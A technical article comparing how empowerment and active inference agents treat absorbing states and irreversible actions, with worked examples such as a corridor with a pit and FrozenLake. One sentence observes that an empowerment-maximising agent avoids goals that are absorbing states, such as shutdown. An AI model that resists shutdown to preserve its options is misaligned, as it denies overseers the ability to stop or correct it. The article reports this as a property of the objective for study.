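# Irreversible outcomes and the preservation of options in empowerment and active inference agents

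## Absorbing states and the two objectives

An absorbing state is a state that an agent can never leave. Death is the usual example. A robot that has burnt out its only motor is also in one, as is a player whose game has ended. These states matter in designing autonomous agents because an agent cannot correct a mistake that leads to one.

Empowerment and active inference are theories of intrinsic motivation, or what can drive an agent that receives no external reward, and they treat absorbing states differently. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. It holds that an agent should seek influence over its own future. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed active inference, which describes an agent that expects certain outcomes and acts to bring them about while reducing its uncertainty about the world.

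### A small decision process

Researchers describe both kinds of agent with a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) built a small one. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Its state is its position together with its energy, which never exceeds 30 units. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Every step uses one unit of energy, and landing on a source that holds food adds 15. An agent whose energy reaches zero must stay where it is forever.

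A transition probability is the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. Movement on this grid is certain, so an agent that chooses "left" goes left unless a wall is in the way. Food sources empty and refill at random, and the agent can learn whether a source holds food only by standing on it. Anywhere else, it is equally likely to observe food or no food, whatever the source holds. It therefore has to plan with beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to things it cannot see.

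A policy is the agent's rule for acting. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in its common sense, the probability of each action in each state. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a sequence of actions, as does much of the active inference literature. The two usages are equivalent for a single step but differ over many, because a fixed sequence cannot respond to what the agent sees along the way. Some later versions of active inference plan recursively for that reason.

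The horizon is the number of steps, n, that the agent looks ahead. A discount factor limits how far the agent looks ahead more gradually, by multiplying the weight of each successive step by a number between 0 and 1. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it to 0.99 for their active inference agent, which amounts to looking about 100 steps ahead. Their empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, to limit computation. With five actions available at each step, there are 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten.

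### Three things that cannot be undone

In the grid, every state with zero energy is an absorbing state. The words "whatever it does" matter in the definition because an agent's recent history may not reveal that it is in such a state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) gives the example of an object that has fallen to the floor beyond a robot's workspace. Each moment looks exactly like the last, as it would if the object were resting safely on a table. A program that has learned to judge reversibility from the order of events cannot tell the two cases apart, because they differ in what would happen if the robot took other actions.

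An absorbing region is a set of states that the agent can move around in but cannot leave. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that enters such a region by pushing an object out of its own reach. The arm can still take up as many positions as before, but it can never again reach a state in which it holds the object.

The category of irreversible actions is broader still, covering any action that makes some previously reachable state unreachable. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives two everyday examples, breaking a glass when only glue is available and mixing cream into coffee. Neither traps the agent, and the second is usually intended. This is one reason researchers who penalise agents for irreversible side effects have to decide which ones count.

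An action is irreversible exactly when the agent cannot get back to the state in which it acted. If it can get back, it can still reach every state it could reach before; otherwise, it has lost at least the starting state. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) builds its formal definitions on the same idea, for actions with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if, after every outcome, some policy may lead back to the starting state. It is strongly reversible if return remains possible throughout and the policy can end only in that state. An action that is not weakly reversible in any relevant state is irreversible.

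Entering an absorbing state is thus always irreversible, but most irreversible actions don't lead to one. Much of the theory of learning agents assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversibility. Without that assumption, even a small risk of absorption at each step accumulates. As *REVERSAL-BENCH* sets out, the chance of having avoided absorption is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step, so an agent that runs a 1% risk per step has about a 37% chance of not having been absorbed after 100 steps.

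### Mutual information and channel capacity

Empowerment uses the mathematics of information theory. The basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The flip of a fair coin has one bit of entropy, and the flip of a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

An agent might have two actions, left and right, each of which works nine times in ten and otherwise moves the agent the opposite way. If the agent picks its action by tossing a fair coin, an onlooker who does not know the action has one bit of uncertainty about where the agent will end up. Learning the action reduces this uncertainty to 0.47 bits, which remain because the action sometimes fails. The mutual information between action and outcome is the difference, 0.53 bits.

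The mutual information depends on how often the agent chooses each action. If it chooses left nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits. If it always chooses left, the mutual information is zero, because the onlooker then learns nothing new about the outcome from knowing the action. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities could give. Here it is 0.53 bits, even for an agent that always goes left, because capacity depends only on how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

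### Empowerment

Empowerment is the channel capacity between what the agent does over the next n steps and the state that follows:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sₙ)

Here s is the current state, A is the sequence of n actions, Sₙ is the state after the last action, I is mutual information, and p(a) is the probability that the agent would choose each sequence. Because the formula takes the maximum over p(a), it measures potential influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) write in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that an agent "will only calculate how it *could* affect the world". Effective empowerment is a separate quantity that measures the information an agent's actual policies carry.

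In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different end states the agent can reach. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent with four moves on an endless grid has four possible end states, so its empowerment is two bits. On Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, where the agent can also stay put, an agent in the central cell has five end states one step ahead, or 2.32 bits. In a corner without food, two of the moves run into walls, which leaves three end states, or 1.58 bits. A dead agent has only one end state, so its empowerment is zero.

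The horizon can matter a great deal. Over one step, an agent in the central cell with one unit of energy left also scores 2.32 bits, although it will be dead in all five of its end states, because the formula counts only the end states and not what the agent could do from them. Over five steps, the starving agent still has only five end states, while a well-fed agent in the same cell can reach all 25 cells and scores at least 4.64 bits.

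With noise, the count becomes what Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) call an effective number of end states in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. They computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that moves at random one time in five. Across the locations they plotted, it ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or about 5 to 16 effective end states. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats. Empowerment was higher near a waiting passenger because the driver could do something there that was impossible elsewhere.

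Two choices in the definition of empowerment affect what counts as an option. The first is whether to use the end state or the agent's observation of it. Many versions use the observation, so only influence the agent can perceive counts. Uncertainty about the starting point also lowers empowerment. Salge and colleagues' grid agent drops from two bits to zero if it has no idea where it is. The second choice is whether the agent commits to its actions in advance. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv assumed that it does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on what has happened so far. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, do the same and also replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time set by the discount factor.

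### Expected free energy

An active inference agent scores each plan by its expected free energy and favours plans with low scores. The score depends on the agent's prior preferences, a probability distribution over outcomes that serves as its goal. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes this distribution as built in, a model of the conditions a living thing must stay within to persist. Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn the distribution.

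Since preferences are probabilities, the penalty for an outcome is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, again measured in nats. An outcome with a preference of one half has a penalty of 0.69 nats. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave zero energy a preference of one in a million, so the agent incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats for each step it is dead. A designer can also start with utilities and convert them to preferences by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the gaps between utilities matter, because adding the same amount to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged. A gap of three nats means that the agent expects one outcome about 20 times as often as the other.

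Expected free energy has two common forms in the literature. In both, Q stands for what the agent predicts under the plan, P for its preferences, o for an observation and s for the hidden state that generates it.

G = D[Q(o) ‖ P(o)] + average of H(o given s)

G = average of −ln P(o) − average of D[Q(s given o) ‖ Q(s)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The first line is risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes that the plan should bring and the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how uncertain the observation would remain if the agent knew the state. The second line is expected cost minus information gain, where information gain is how far the agent expects the observation to shift its beliefs. (Usage varies: Sajid and colleagues call the divergence in the first line "expected cost".)

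Suppose an agent thinks a food source is equally likely to be full or empty, and has no preference between seeing it full and seeing it empty. If it goes to the source, it will see which is true. Risk is zero, because it predicts each sight half the time and prefers them equally, and ambiguity is zero, so G is zero. In the second form, expected cost and information gain are both 0.69 nats, so G is again zero. If the agent stays away, it is equally likely to observe "full" or "empty" whatever the state of the source. Risk is still zero, but ambiguity is now 0.69 nats. Expected cost is also 0.69 nats, and there is no information gain to subtract. G is therefore 0.69 nats in both forms, which makes going to look the better action by that amount.

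*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) shows that this agreement is exact as long as the preferences are over observations. Many models instead place the preferences over hidden states. Risk plus ambiguity is then only an upper bound on the second form, and the best plan under one may not be the best under the other. A designer also can't always translate between the two kinds of preference. Champion and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reads correctly 60% of the time and an agent that wants one reading 80% of the time. The preferences over states that would produce this are 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. These problems don't arise when the agent observes the state directly, because ambiguity is then zero and both forms reduce to the divergence between predicted and preferred states.

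Risk is lowest when a plan's predicted outcomes match the agent's whole preference distribution. For an agent with preferences of 60% and 40% over two outcomes, a plan that makes the preferred outcome certain has a risk of 0.51 nats, while a plan that yields the two in those proportions has a risk of zero. The agent therefore has some reason to keep its future varied, but only as varied as its preferences.

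### The question

Empowerment measures the options a state leaves open, and expected free energy measures how well a plan's outcomes fit the agent's preferences, so the two can rank the same irreversible step in opposite ways. Take a world of six states, all visible to the agent. From any of five open states it can step to any of the six, and the sixth is absorbing. One-step empowerment is 2.58 bits in an open state and zero in the absorbing state, whatever the absorbing state is. An active inference agent, by contrast, chooses the step with the lowest expected free energy. If its preference is 90% for the absorbing state and 2% for each of the others, that quantity is 0.11 nats for stepping into the absorbing state and 3.9 for stepping to an open one, so the agent goes in and stays. If the preference for the absorbing state is instead one in a million, with the rest shared equally among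 the open states, the values are 13.8 and 1.6 nats, and the agent keeps out. The dispute is over which of these behaviours a designer should want, and whether anything in active inference other than the preferences would keep an agent from taking an irreversible step.

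## The case for empowerment: zero in an absorbing state

An agent that seeks empowerment avoids absorbing states because its actions there would have no effect. Its designer doesn't have to list the ways it might be destroyed or decide how bad each would be.

### Options without a list of dangers

Designers usually tell an adaptive system what to aim for by writing a utility function, which scores situations. In their original 2005 paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv complained that designers have to write and adjust a new function for each system and task. Animals can't rely on a function tailored to every danger, because one wrong action can kill an animal and populations are too small for evolution to test every behaviour and weed out the fatal ones. Klyubin and colleagues therefore looked for a single quantity that any animal could work out from its immediate surroundings.

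Empowerment is based on what several familiar goods have in common, which is that they give an agent more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and so reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that, other things being equal, the player with more available moves does better, and they called this mobility. Empowerment extends mobility to worlds in which actions can fail or several actions can have the same result.

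Being prepared has value even before anyone knows what for. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate this with a corkscrew in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without comparing the lives they might lead with and without it. Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the penalty taker and so stands in the middle of the goal.

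The argument relies on an asymmetry, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) illustrate in *Keep Your Options Open* with a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The agent can easily make an upright pole fall to the right if asked, but raising a fallen pole is harder. It is therefore better to keep the pole upright while waiting for an unknown instruction.

They also tested the idea in a simulation where the agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. The agent calculated the empowerment of each position over the 1,024 possible sequences of the next ten pushes. It then chose the push that led to the highest expected empowerment. This rule balanced the pole, although nobody had given the agent that goal. When the pole started at rest, empowerment generally rose towards the vertical. Beyond a critical angle it dropped abruptly to zero, because the pole would then fall within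 ten steps whatever the agent did. Jung and colleagues later extended the result to agents that have to learn how the pole moves while they act.

One drawback, as Salge and colleagues point out, is that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that offers few options, however much its designer wants it to. The extreme case is a goal that is itself an absorbing state, such as shutdown.

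### Why the value is zero

Salge and colleagues treat the loss of all empowerment as equivalent to death, and conclude that maximising empowerment gives an agent "a natural drive for death aversion". Empowerment is zero in such a state because every action leads back to the same state, as Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*.

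The proof takes a few lines. The mutual information between a sequence of actions, A, and the state that follows, Sₙ, is an average of divergences:

I(A; Sₙ) = sum over a of p(a) × D[P(Sₙ given a) ‖ P(Sₙ)]

Each divergence compares what follows one sequence with what follows on average. In an absorbing state, every sequence leads to the same distribution of outcomes, so the average is that distribution too. Every divergence is therefore zero, and so is the sum for any choice of p(a). Empowerment is the maximum of this sum over p(a), so it is also zero. Mutual information can't be negative, so no state can have lower empowerment.

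The proof holds even if the world keeps changing. Suppose a robot's motors have burnt out but its camera still works, and a lamp in the room flickers at random. The camera is equally likely to show light or dark, so the observation has one bit of entropy, and a measure that rewarded variety alone would give the robot one bit. Its empowerment is still zero, because its commands don't affect these probabilities.

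The converse also holds. If two action sequences lead to different distributions, an agent that tossed a coin to choose between them would convey some information, so its empowerment would be above zero. A score of zero therefore means that nothing the agent does within the horizon affects where it ends up. The agent's state need not be absorbing, however. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, has no influence over the next hour but will wake up afterwards. Empowerment can also be positive in an absorbing region, and going through a one-way door into an equally large room may not reduce it.

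### Having options and using them

The argument so far concerns potential empowerment, not the effective empowerment of an agent's actual policies. Ji and colleagues show that the two lead to different behaviour, using the example of a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays there, because from the top it could go down any side. An agent that maximises effective empowerment learns to go down in as many different directions as it can.

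In the formal version, the agent picks a numbered way of behaving, called a "skill", and follows it until a random stopping time. Effective empowerment is how much an onlooker can learn from the skill's number about the state in which the agent stops. Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from the same starting state. An agent that seeks potential empowerment receives that of each state it visits as a reward, with later rewards discounted.

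Only this agent has a reason to avoid dead ends. One of Ji and colleagues' proofs uses a starting state from which each skill leads directly to its own absorbing state. The agent's final state therefore identifies the skill, unless the agent stops before moving. With K skills and a discount factor γ, effective empowerment is γ log K, the maximum available from that starting state. For four skills and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 1.98 bits.

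The score would be the same if the four absorbing states were four ordinary rooms in which the agent chose to remain. If the agent sometimes slipped out of the rooms into a shared hallway, the absorbing states would score higher, because the agent could not leave the one its skill had led it to. An agent that maximises effective empowerment could therefore learn several distinguishable ways to destroy itself. An agent that seeks potential empowerment would receive nothing at any step after entering an absorbing state, so it would avoid such states if it had a better alternative.

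This matters in practice because the methods that work at scale maximise effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues include the method from *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) among these. They know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in continuous worlds with many dimensions. The case for empowerment as a safeguard therefore applies to potential empowerment, which researchers have so far maximised mostly in small or simple worlds.

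### Central states and unknown rewards

The claim that having options helps an agent achieve almost any later goal was long a conjecture, which Salge and colleagues called the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues proved part of it.

They first showed that states with high potential empowerment are central, in the sense that widely different futures are open from them. Each policy an agent might follow from a given state implies a forecast of how it will divide its future time among all states, with later time discounted. Potential empowerment is the radius of the set of these forecasts, which is the distance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the best central forecast to the farthest one. In an absorbing state, every policy implies the same forecast, so the set is a single point and potential empowerment is zero.

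A state can be central in this sense without being in the middle of the map. In one of their experiments, parts of a five-by-five grid were closed to an agent without a key, and the agent fetched the key before settling in the middle. In another, a wall with a small opening in one corner divided an eight-by-eight grid. Empowerment was highest in the middle of each half with a discount factor of 0.5, but highest around the opening with a discount factor of 0.95, because the agent could soon get deep into either half from there.

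Ji and colleagues then asked how well an agent would do if it learned its goal only after reaching a state. They gave every state a random reward, with an average of zero and a variance equal to the number of states, and let the agent choose the skill with the best expected reward. An agent with no choice of skill would average zero. They proved that in a world with a finite number of states, an agent that can choose averages at least about half the information that its skills carry, in nats. Two bits of empowerment, or 1.39 nats, therefore guarantee an average reward of about 0.69.

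The guarantee is only a minimum, so the state with more empowerment is not always the better one. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which two skills reach two targets with certainty and a state from which three skills each reach their own target 23 times in 30, and otherwise end at one of the other two. Empowerment over the targets is 1 bit in the first state and 0.57 bits in the second, yet the second gives the higher average reward, 0.95 against 0.80 (figures recalculated from their set-up). The comparison slightly favours the second state, because their scaling makes individual rewards larger when there are three targets. With equally variable rewards, the first state would give a slightly higher average. But their conclusion still holds if the three skills succeed five times in six, because the second state then gives the higher average even with equally variable rewards, while its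 empowerment is still only 0.77 bits.

Outside these conditions the guarantee can fail completely. In a continuous world, a million distinguishable end states could all lie within a millimetre of each other. Being able to choose among them gives an agent nearly 20 bits of empowerment, but if rewards vary smoothly with position, the states will all have almost the same reward. The guarantee also depends on treating every state's reward alike. If rewards vary only in ways that the agent's skills don't affect, the agent can have any amount of empowerment and gain nothing by choosing.

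These failures arise only when comparing states in which the agent still has some influence. If potential empowerment is zero, all policies lead to the same future, so no reward, however it is distributed, can make one policy better than another. Empowerment is therefore more reliable for identifying states that leave an agent helpless than for judging which of two other states is more useful.

### A corridor with a pit

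A state next to an absorbing state can still score well, even though the absorbing state itself scores zero. The following example is an original illustration, not a published result. An agent in a long corridor, one cell wide, can move left, move right or stay at each step. Its moves always work, and it looks two steps ahead. The left end of the corridor is either a plain wall or a pit from which the agent can never climb out. Since nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after two steps.

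| Where the agent is | Possible end states after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Far from either end | Five cells | 2.32 bits |
| Next to the pit | The pit and three cells | 2 bits |
| Next to the wall | Three cells | 1.58 bits |
| In the pit | The pit | 0 bits |

The agent scores higher next to the pit than next to the wall because falling in is one more outcome it can reach. Until the agent falls in, that outcome counts as much as any other. If an ordinary cell replaced the pit, the agent's score beside it would still be exactly 2 bits.

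If the agent compares the empowerment of the states it could enter next, it moves away from the pit, because empowerment is zero in the pit, 2 bits where the agent is and 2.32 bits one cell to the right. But it may take large risks when its moves are unreliable. Suppose it has to choose between a post beside the pit, with 2 bits of empowerment, and a post beside the wall, with 1.58 bits, and that it may fall in on the way to the first but will be safe once it arrives. Expected empowerment is higher for the post beside the pit as long as the chance of falling in is below 21%, because 79% of 2 bits is 1.58 bits. The agent would accept about a one-in-five risk of losing all its options in order to gain 0.42 bits.

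A designer can also make death look like several options by describing it in more detail. If the corridor had two pits within reach and the agent's state recorded which one it was in, the pits would count as two outcomes. For the same reason, the four absorbing states in Ji and colleagues' proof give nearly 2 bits of empowerment to an agent that has not yet entered one.

### Ends beyond the horizon

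Now suppose that part of the corridor is sealed off and that its floor will collapse in three steps, dropping the agent into the pit whatever it does. After two steps the agent could still be in any of five cells, so its two-step empowerment is 2.32 bits, the same as in a safe corridor. One step later, every two-step sequence ends in the pit, so empowerment is zero. This drop comes too late for the agent to avoid the pit, and two-step empowerment would have given an agent outside the sealed section no reason to stay out.

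Christov-Moore and colleagues say that an agent's integrity is compromised once it is bound to enter a terminal state whatever policy it follows. They expect higher empowerment to generally go with greater integrity, but note that the horizon strongly affects how an agent behaves. The doomed agent in the corridor still has all of its two-step empowerment, even though its integrity is compromised.

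Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of their model. In their example, a predator that spends energy on a chase has fewer options in the short term, but a successful hunt prolongs its life and so gives it more options later. Whether empowerment favours the chase depends on how far ahead the predator looks.

A longer horizon is the obvious remedy, but empowerment soon becomes impractical to compute as the horizon grows, which is why Mylonas and Moreno-Bote stopped at five steps. Salge and colleagues also point out that over 100 steps, an agent in a ten-by-ten maze can get from any cell to any other, so every cell has the same empowerment and the agent has no reason to prefer one. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because gods with unlimited power would have nothing to choose between. This matters less for avoiding absorbing states. If the maze contained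 a pit, the open cells would all have the same empowerment, but the pit would still have zero, as would any place from which the agent was certain to fall in within 100 steps.

Unavoidable risk is more damaging. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of dying at each step whatever it does, and could otherwise reach any of 100 cells. It has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps, so its 100-step empowerment is 37% of 6.64 bits, or 2.4 bits. Over 1,000 steps its empowerment is about 0.0003 bits, almost the same as a dead agent's zero.

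A long horizon also exaggerates avoidable risks if the calculation assumes that the agent commits to its actions in advance. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra built a grid world in which an agent that moves blindly around the open centre is more likely to suffer a reset the longer its action sequence. The best location was a corridor in the top-left corner when the calculation used fixed sequences, but the centre when it let the agent react to what it saw. They compare using fixed sequences to crossing a city with every step decided in advance, which would almost certainly end in being hit by a car. Salge and colleagues had expected the difference between the two methods to be small in most cases, but here it changed which location the agent preferred.

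### Adding up empowerment over time

A better way to handle the horizon problem is to keep the horizon short but add up the empowerment of every state the agent expects to pass through. Ji and colleagues define their agent this way. In the corridor, 2 bits at every step with a discount factor of 0.99 add up to 2 / (1 − 0.99), or 200 bits, and an agent that enters the pit loses all of them. The sum also handles the collapsing floor. Staying safely in the middle of the corridor yields 232 bits, while an agent in the sealed section can collect at most 7 before the floor gives way. As long as the agent can predict the collapse, it has good reason to stay out.

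Adding up also makes the agent far more careful about risks that recur. Suppose the post beside the pit is never quite safe, and the agent may slip in at any step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it prefers the post beside the wall once the chance of slipping exceeds about 0.26% per step. (This ignores the tiny effect of the slipping itself on empowerment.)

A single risk with a lasting reward is different. If the danger lies only on the way to the post, success brings 200 bits in total and the post beside the wall brings 158. Adding up has multiplied both the gain and the loss by 100, so the ratio between the two totals is the same as before, and the agent will still accept a 21% chance of falling in.

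The penalty for death is also finite. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that had 10 bits of empowerment for 23 steps and then died would collect 206 bits, more than the 200 it would get from living forever with 2 bits per step. Zero is the lowest score a state can have, but how much an agent will give up to avoid it depends on the discount factor and on how much empowerment it could have elsewhere. A designer who considers some outcome far worse than a loss of options cannot express this with empowerment alone.

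## The case for active inference: preferences set the cost of an irreversible outcome

Empowerment is zero in every absorbing state, whether that state is a goal or a disaster. This matters in FrozenLake, a standard test problem for learning agents, in which an agent has to cross a frozen lake to fetch a Frisbee without falling into a hole. In the version that Sajid and colleagues used, the lake has nine cells, and the agent cannot leave the cell with the Frisbee or the one with the hole. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has the same reason to avoid both. Sajid and colleagues gave their active inference agent a utility of 4 nats for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, so that it expected the Frisbee about 3,000 times as often. It scored 99.9 out of 100 on average.

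The case for active inference begins with irreversible outcomes like the Frisbee. A courier who hands over a parcel and a donor who gives up a kidney can't undo what they did, but both may be right to do it. Active inference can represent this because the penalty for an absorbing state depends on how much the agent prefers that state. Defenders of the theory add that anything that lasts already has survival among its preferences, and that curiosity leads an agent to gather information before it commits. The claim about survival holds up better than the claim about curiosity.

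### Survival as a preference

A thing that has lasted rarely enters states that would destroy it. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* identifies each kind of agent with the set of states its behaviour keeps returning it to. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water. If an agent's preferences describe this set, they give death a very low probability and therefore a high cost. Kiefer calls the resulting aversion to death a survival instinct.

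In active inference, describing death in more detail never reduces the penalty for it, as long as the designer keeps the total preference for death fixed. In empowerment, a more detailed description can make death look like several options. The detail can be realistic, since Kiefer points out that when an agent physically dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and what is left can end up in a great many arrangements rather than a single frozen state. Suppose a designer replaces one dead state, with a preference of one in a million, by a thousand dead states that share the same one in a million equally. An agent that is sure to end up in a particular one of them incurs a penalty of 20.7 nats per step. If it is equally likely to end up in any of them, the penalty is 13.8 nats, the same as with the single dead state.

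The argument from survival applies to living things, which exist only because their ancestors survived. A new robot has no such history, so its designer has to write each fatal outcome into its preferences. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to remove this chore.

Critics have also asked why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't find a dark, empty room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen in it. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discussed this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since restated it. The standard reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, point out that a person starving in the dark would be in a highly surprising state, however predictable the room was. A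 review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives Godfrey-Smith the same answer and adds that the model differs between species and individuals. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat, for example, might well expect to spend long periods in the dark.

The dark room adds no ambiguity to expected free energy, because the agent always sees the same thing there. But if the agent's preferences give being in the room a probability of one in a thousand, each step there adds 6.9 nats. This reply works, but it depends entirely on the preferences. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as a cluster of concerns, one of which is whether anyone can specify the surroundings that an organism is supposed to seek instead.

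### The price of entering

An agent in an absorbing state has only one future, which is more of the same. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use this to work out what the state should cost. Let g⁺ be the cost of one step there and γ the discount factor. The total cost, G⁺, is the cost of the next step plus the discounted cost of everything after it. But everything after it is the same situation again, so its cost is also G⁺:

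G⁺ = g⁺ + γG⁺

Solving for G⁺ gives the terminal cost:

G⁺ = g⁺ / (1 − γ) = −ln P(absorbing state) / (1 − γ)

Here g⁺ is just the risk, because the agent is certain to stay where it is. If its observations remain ambiguous after entry, g⁺ must also include the ambiguity at each step.

A step that is certain to lead into the absorbing state has an expected free energy of g⁺ now and γG⁺ afterwards, which again adds up to G⁺. The agent should therefore enter the state when G⁺ is lower than the expected free energy of its best alternative. It has no separate rule about irreversibility and doesn't need one.

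In one example, a world has ten visible states and every move succeeds. The agent has a preference of 0.7 for an absorbing state and 0.033 for each of the other nine, and its discount factor is 0.9. The total discounted cost is −ln 0.7 / 0.1, or 3.57 nats, if it enters the absorbing state immediately, and −ln 0.033 / 0.1, or 34.0 nats, if it never does. Each step of delay has a cost of 3.40 nats instead of 0.36, so the agent enters immediately.

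In this example the discount factor has no effect on the decision, because it multiplies both totals by ten. It matters when the better alternative is several steps away, because an agent that discounts heavily can then commit itself irreversibly to a much less preferred outcome. Suppose an agent has a preference of 0.2 for an absorbing state next to it, 0.6 for a distant open state and 0.02 for each of ten other states. To reach the distant state, it must spend five steps in those other states. The agent chooses the option with the lower total. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 16.1 nats for entering the absorbing state and 19.0 for making the journey, so the agent enters the absorbing state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 161 and 68, so it makes the journey.

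Chance can also change the decision, and here active inference assigns some value to variety. Schwartenbeck and colleagues split the value of a policy into expected utility and the entropy of the outcomes it may lead to. Expected utility determines the choice when one outcome is much better than the rest, but when several are about equally good, the agent does best with a policy that spreads probability across them. The researchers suggest that this is why people like variety more when they buy chocolate bars than when they buy cars. Champion and colleagues similarly describe the entropy term as keeping options open.

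The effect can be large. Suppose the preference for the absorbing state in the ten-state world is 0.2, and the nine open states share the remaining 0.8 equally. If every move works, the agent can occupy only one open state at a time. The penalty is 24.2 nats for staying out and 16.1 for going in, so the agent goes in. If each step outside lands the agent in one of the nine open states at random, its predicted outcomes match its preferences much better. The penalty for staying out falls to 2.2 nats, so the agent stays out.

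But here the unpredictability of the world lowers the cost without giving the agent any more control. When an agent knows the outcome of its plan, the entropy term does not count the other plans it could have chosen. Empowerment does count them, which is the main difference between the two ideas of keeping options open.

### What curiosity can and cannot do

Expected free energy falls when an agent expects to learn something, so an agent that can learn more outside an absorbing state than inside it has a reason to delay entering it. How much can that reason weigh against the agent's preferences?

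If an unknown never changes, the total information an agent can expect to gain about it cannot exceed the agent's initial entropy over it. This is because the expected gain from a series of observations is the agent's uncertainty before them minus its expected uncertainty after them, and the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative. An agent choosing between a million equally likely hypotheses starts with ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, of entropy. It cannot expect to gain more than that, however many observations it makes and however it chooses them. Discounting future information gain can only reduce the total.

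In the first ten-state example, staying out for good scores 30.4 nats worse than going in. Learning which of a million hypotheses is true is worth at most 13.8 nats, so curiosity about them could delay entry but not prevent it. Each step of delay lowers the score by 3.04 nats, so 13.8 nats could offset about four and a half steps on average. The observations would also have to be very informative. The answer to a yes-or-no question is worth at most 0.69 nats, so an agent that could ask only such questions would not wait even one step.

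Some unknowns, such as the bias of a coin, can take any value in a range. Their entropy sets no such limit, but the gain from each observation shrinks quickly. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), after N visits, the information each visit provides about an action's effects is proportional to 1/N. If every bias is equally likely, a thousand tosses of a coin yield about 3.0 nats in total and ten thousand about 4.2. If an absorbing state were better than tossing the coin by only 0.01 nats per step, the agent would toss it roughly 50 times before entering the absorbing state.

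A designer could give curiosity more weight. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves guarantees for agents that multiply information gain by a weight, provided that the weighted gain from at least one available observation exceeds the expected loss from making it. In the ten-state example with yes-or-no questions, the weight would have to be at least 4.4. This raises the limit on curiosity by the same factor but does not remove it. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) sets the weight automatically by estimating how much loss each unit of information has to offset, and it reduces curiosity as the agent's uncertainty approaches zero or a floor that no observation can lower. This suits an agent that is supposed to finish exploring and act, but the agent loses its protection against commitment as its curiosity falls.

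Curiosity has no influence on the choice of plan in one common class of models. A linear-Gaussian model predicts each state and sensor reading as a weighted sum of earlier quantities plus bell-shaped noise of a fixed size. If a thermometer is equally noisy everywhere, the agent learns the same amount wherever it takes a reading, so the information term is the same for every plan. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) warns that modellers can easily miss this because the term is still in the formula. The term affects the choice again when the noise depends on the state, because some places are then better to observe from than others.

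The important exception to the limit is a hidden state that keeps changing, because the agent's uncertainty then never runs out. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, a full food source has a 20% chance of emptying at each step, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. An agent that watches one source continuously gains 0.50 nats per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to 50 nats, far more than an agent could learn about a million fixed hypotheses. But curiosity keeps the agent out permanently only if the gain per step is larger than the saving per step from going in. In the first ten-state example, that saving is 3.04 nats, so a gain of 0.50 would not be enough.

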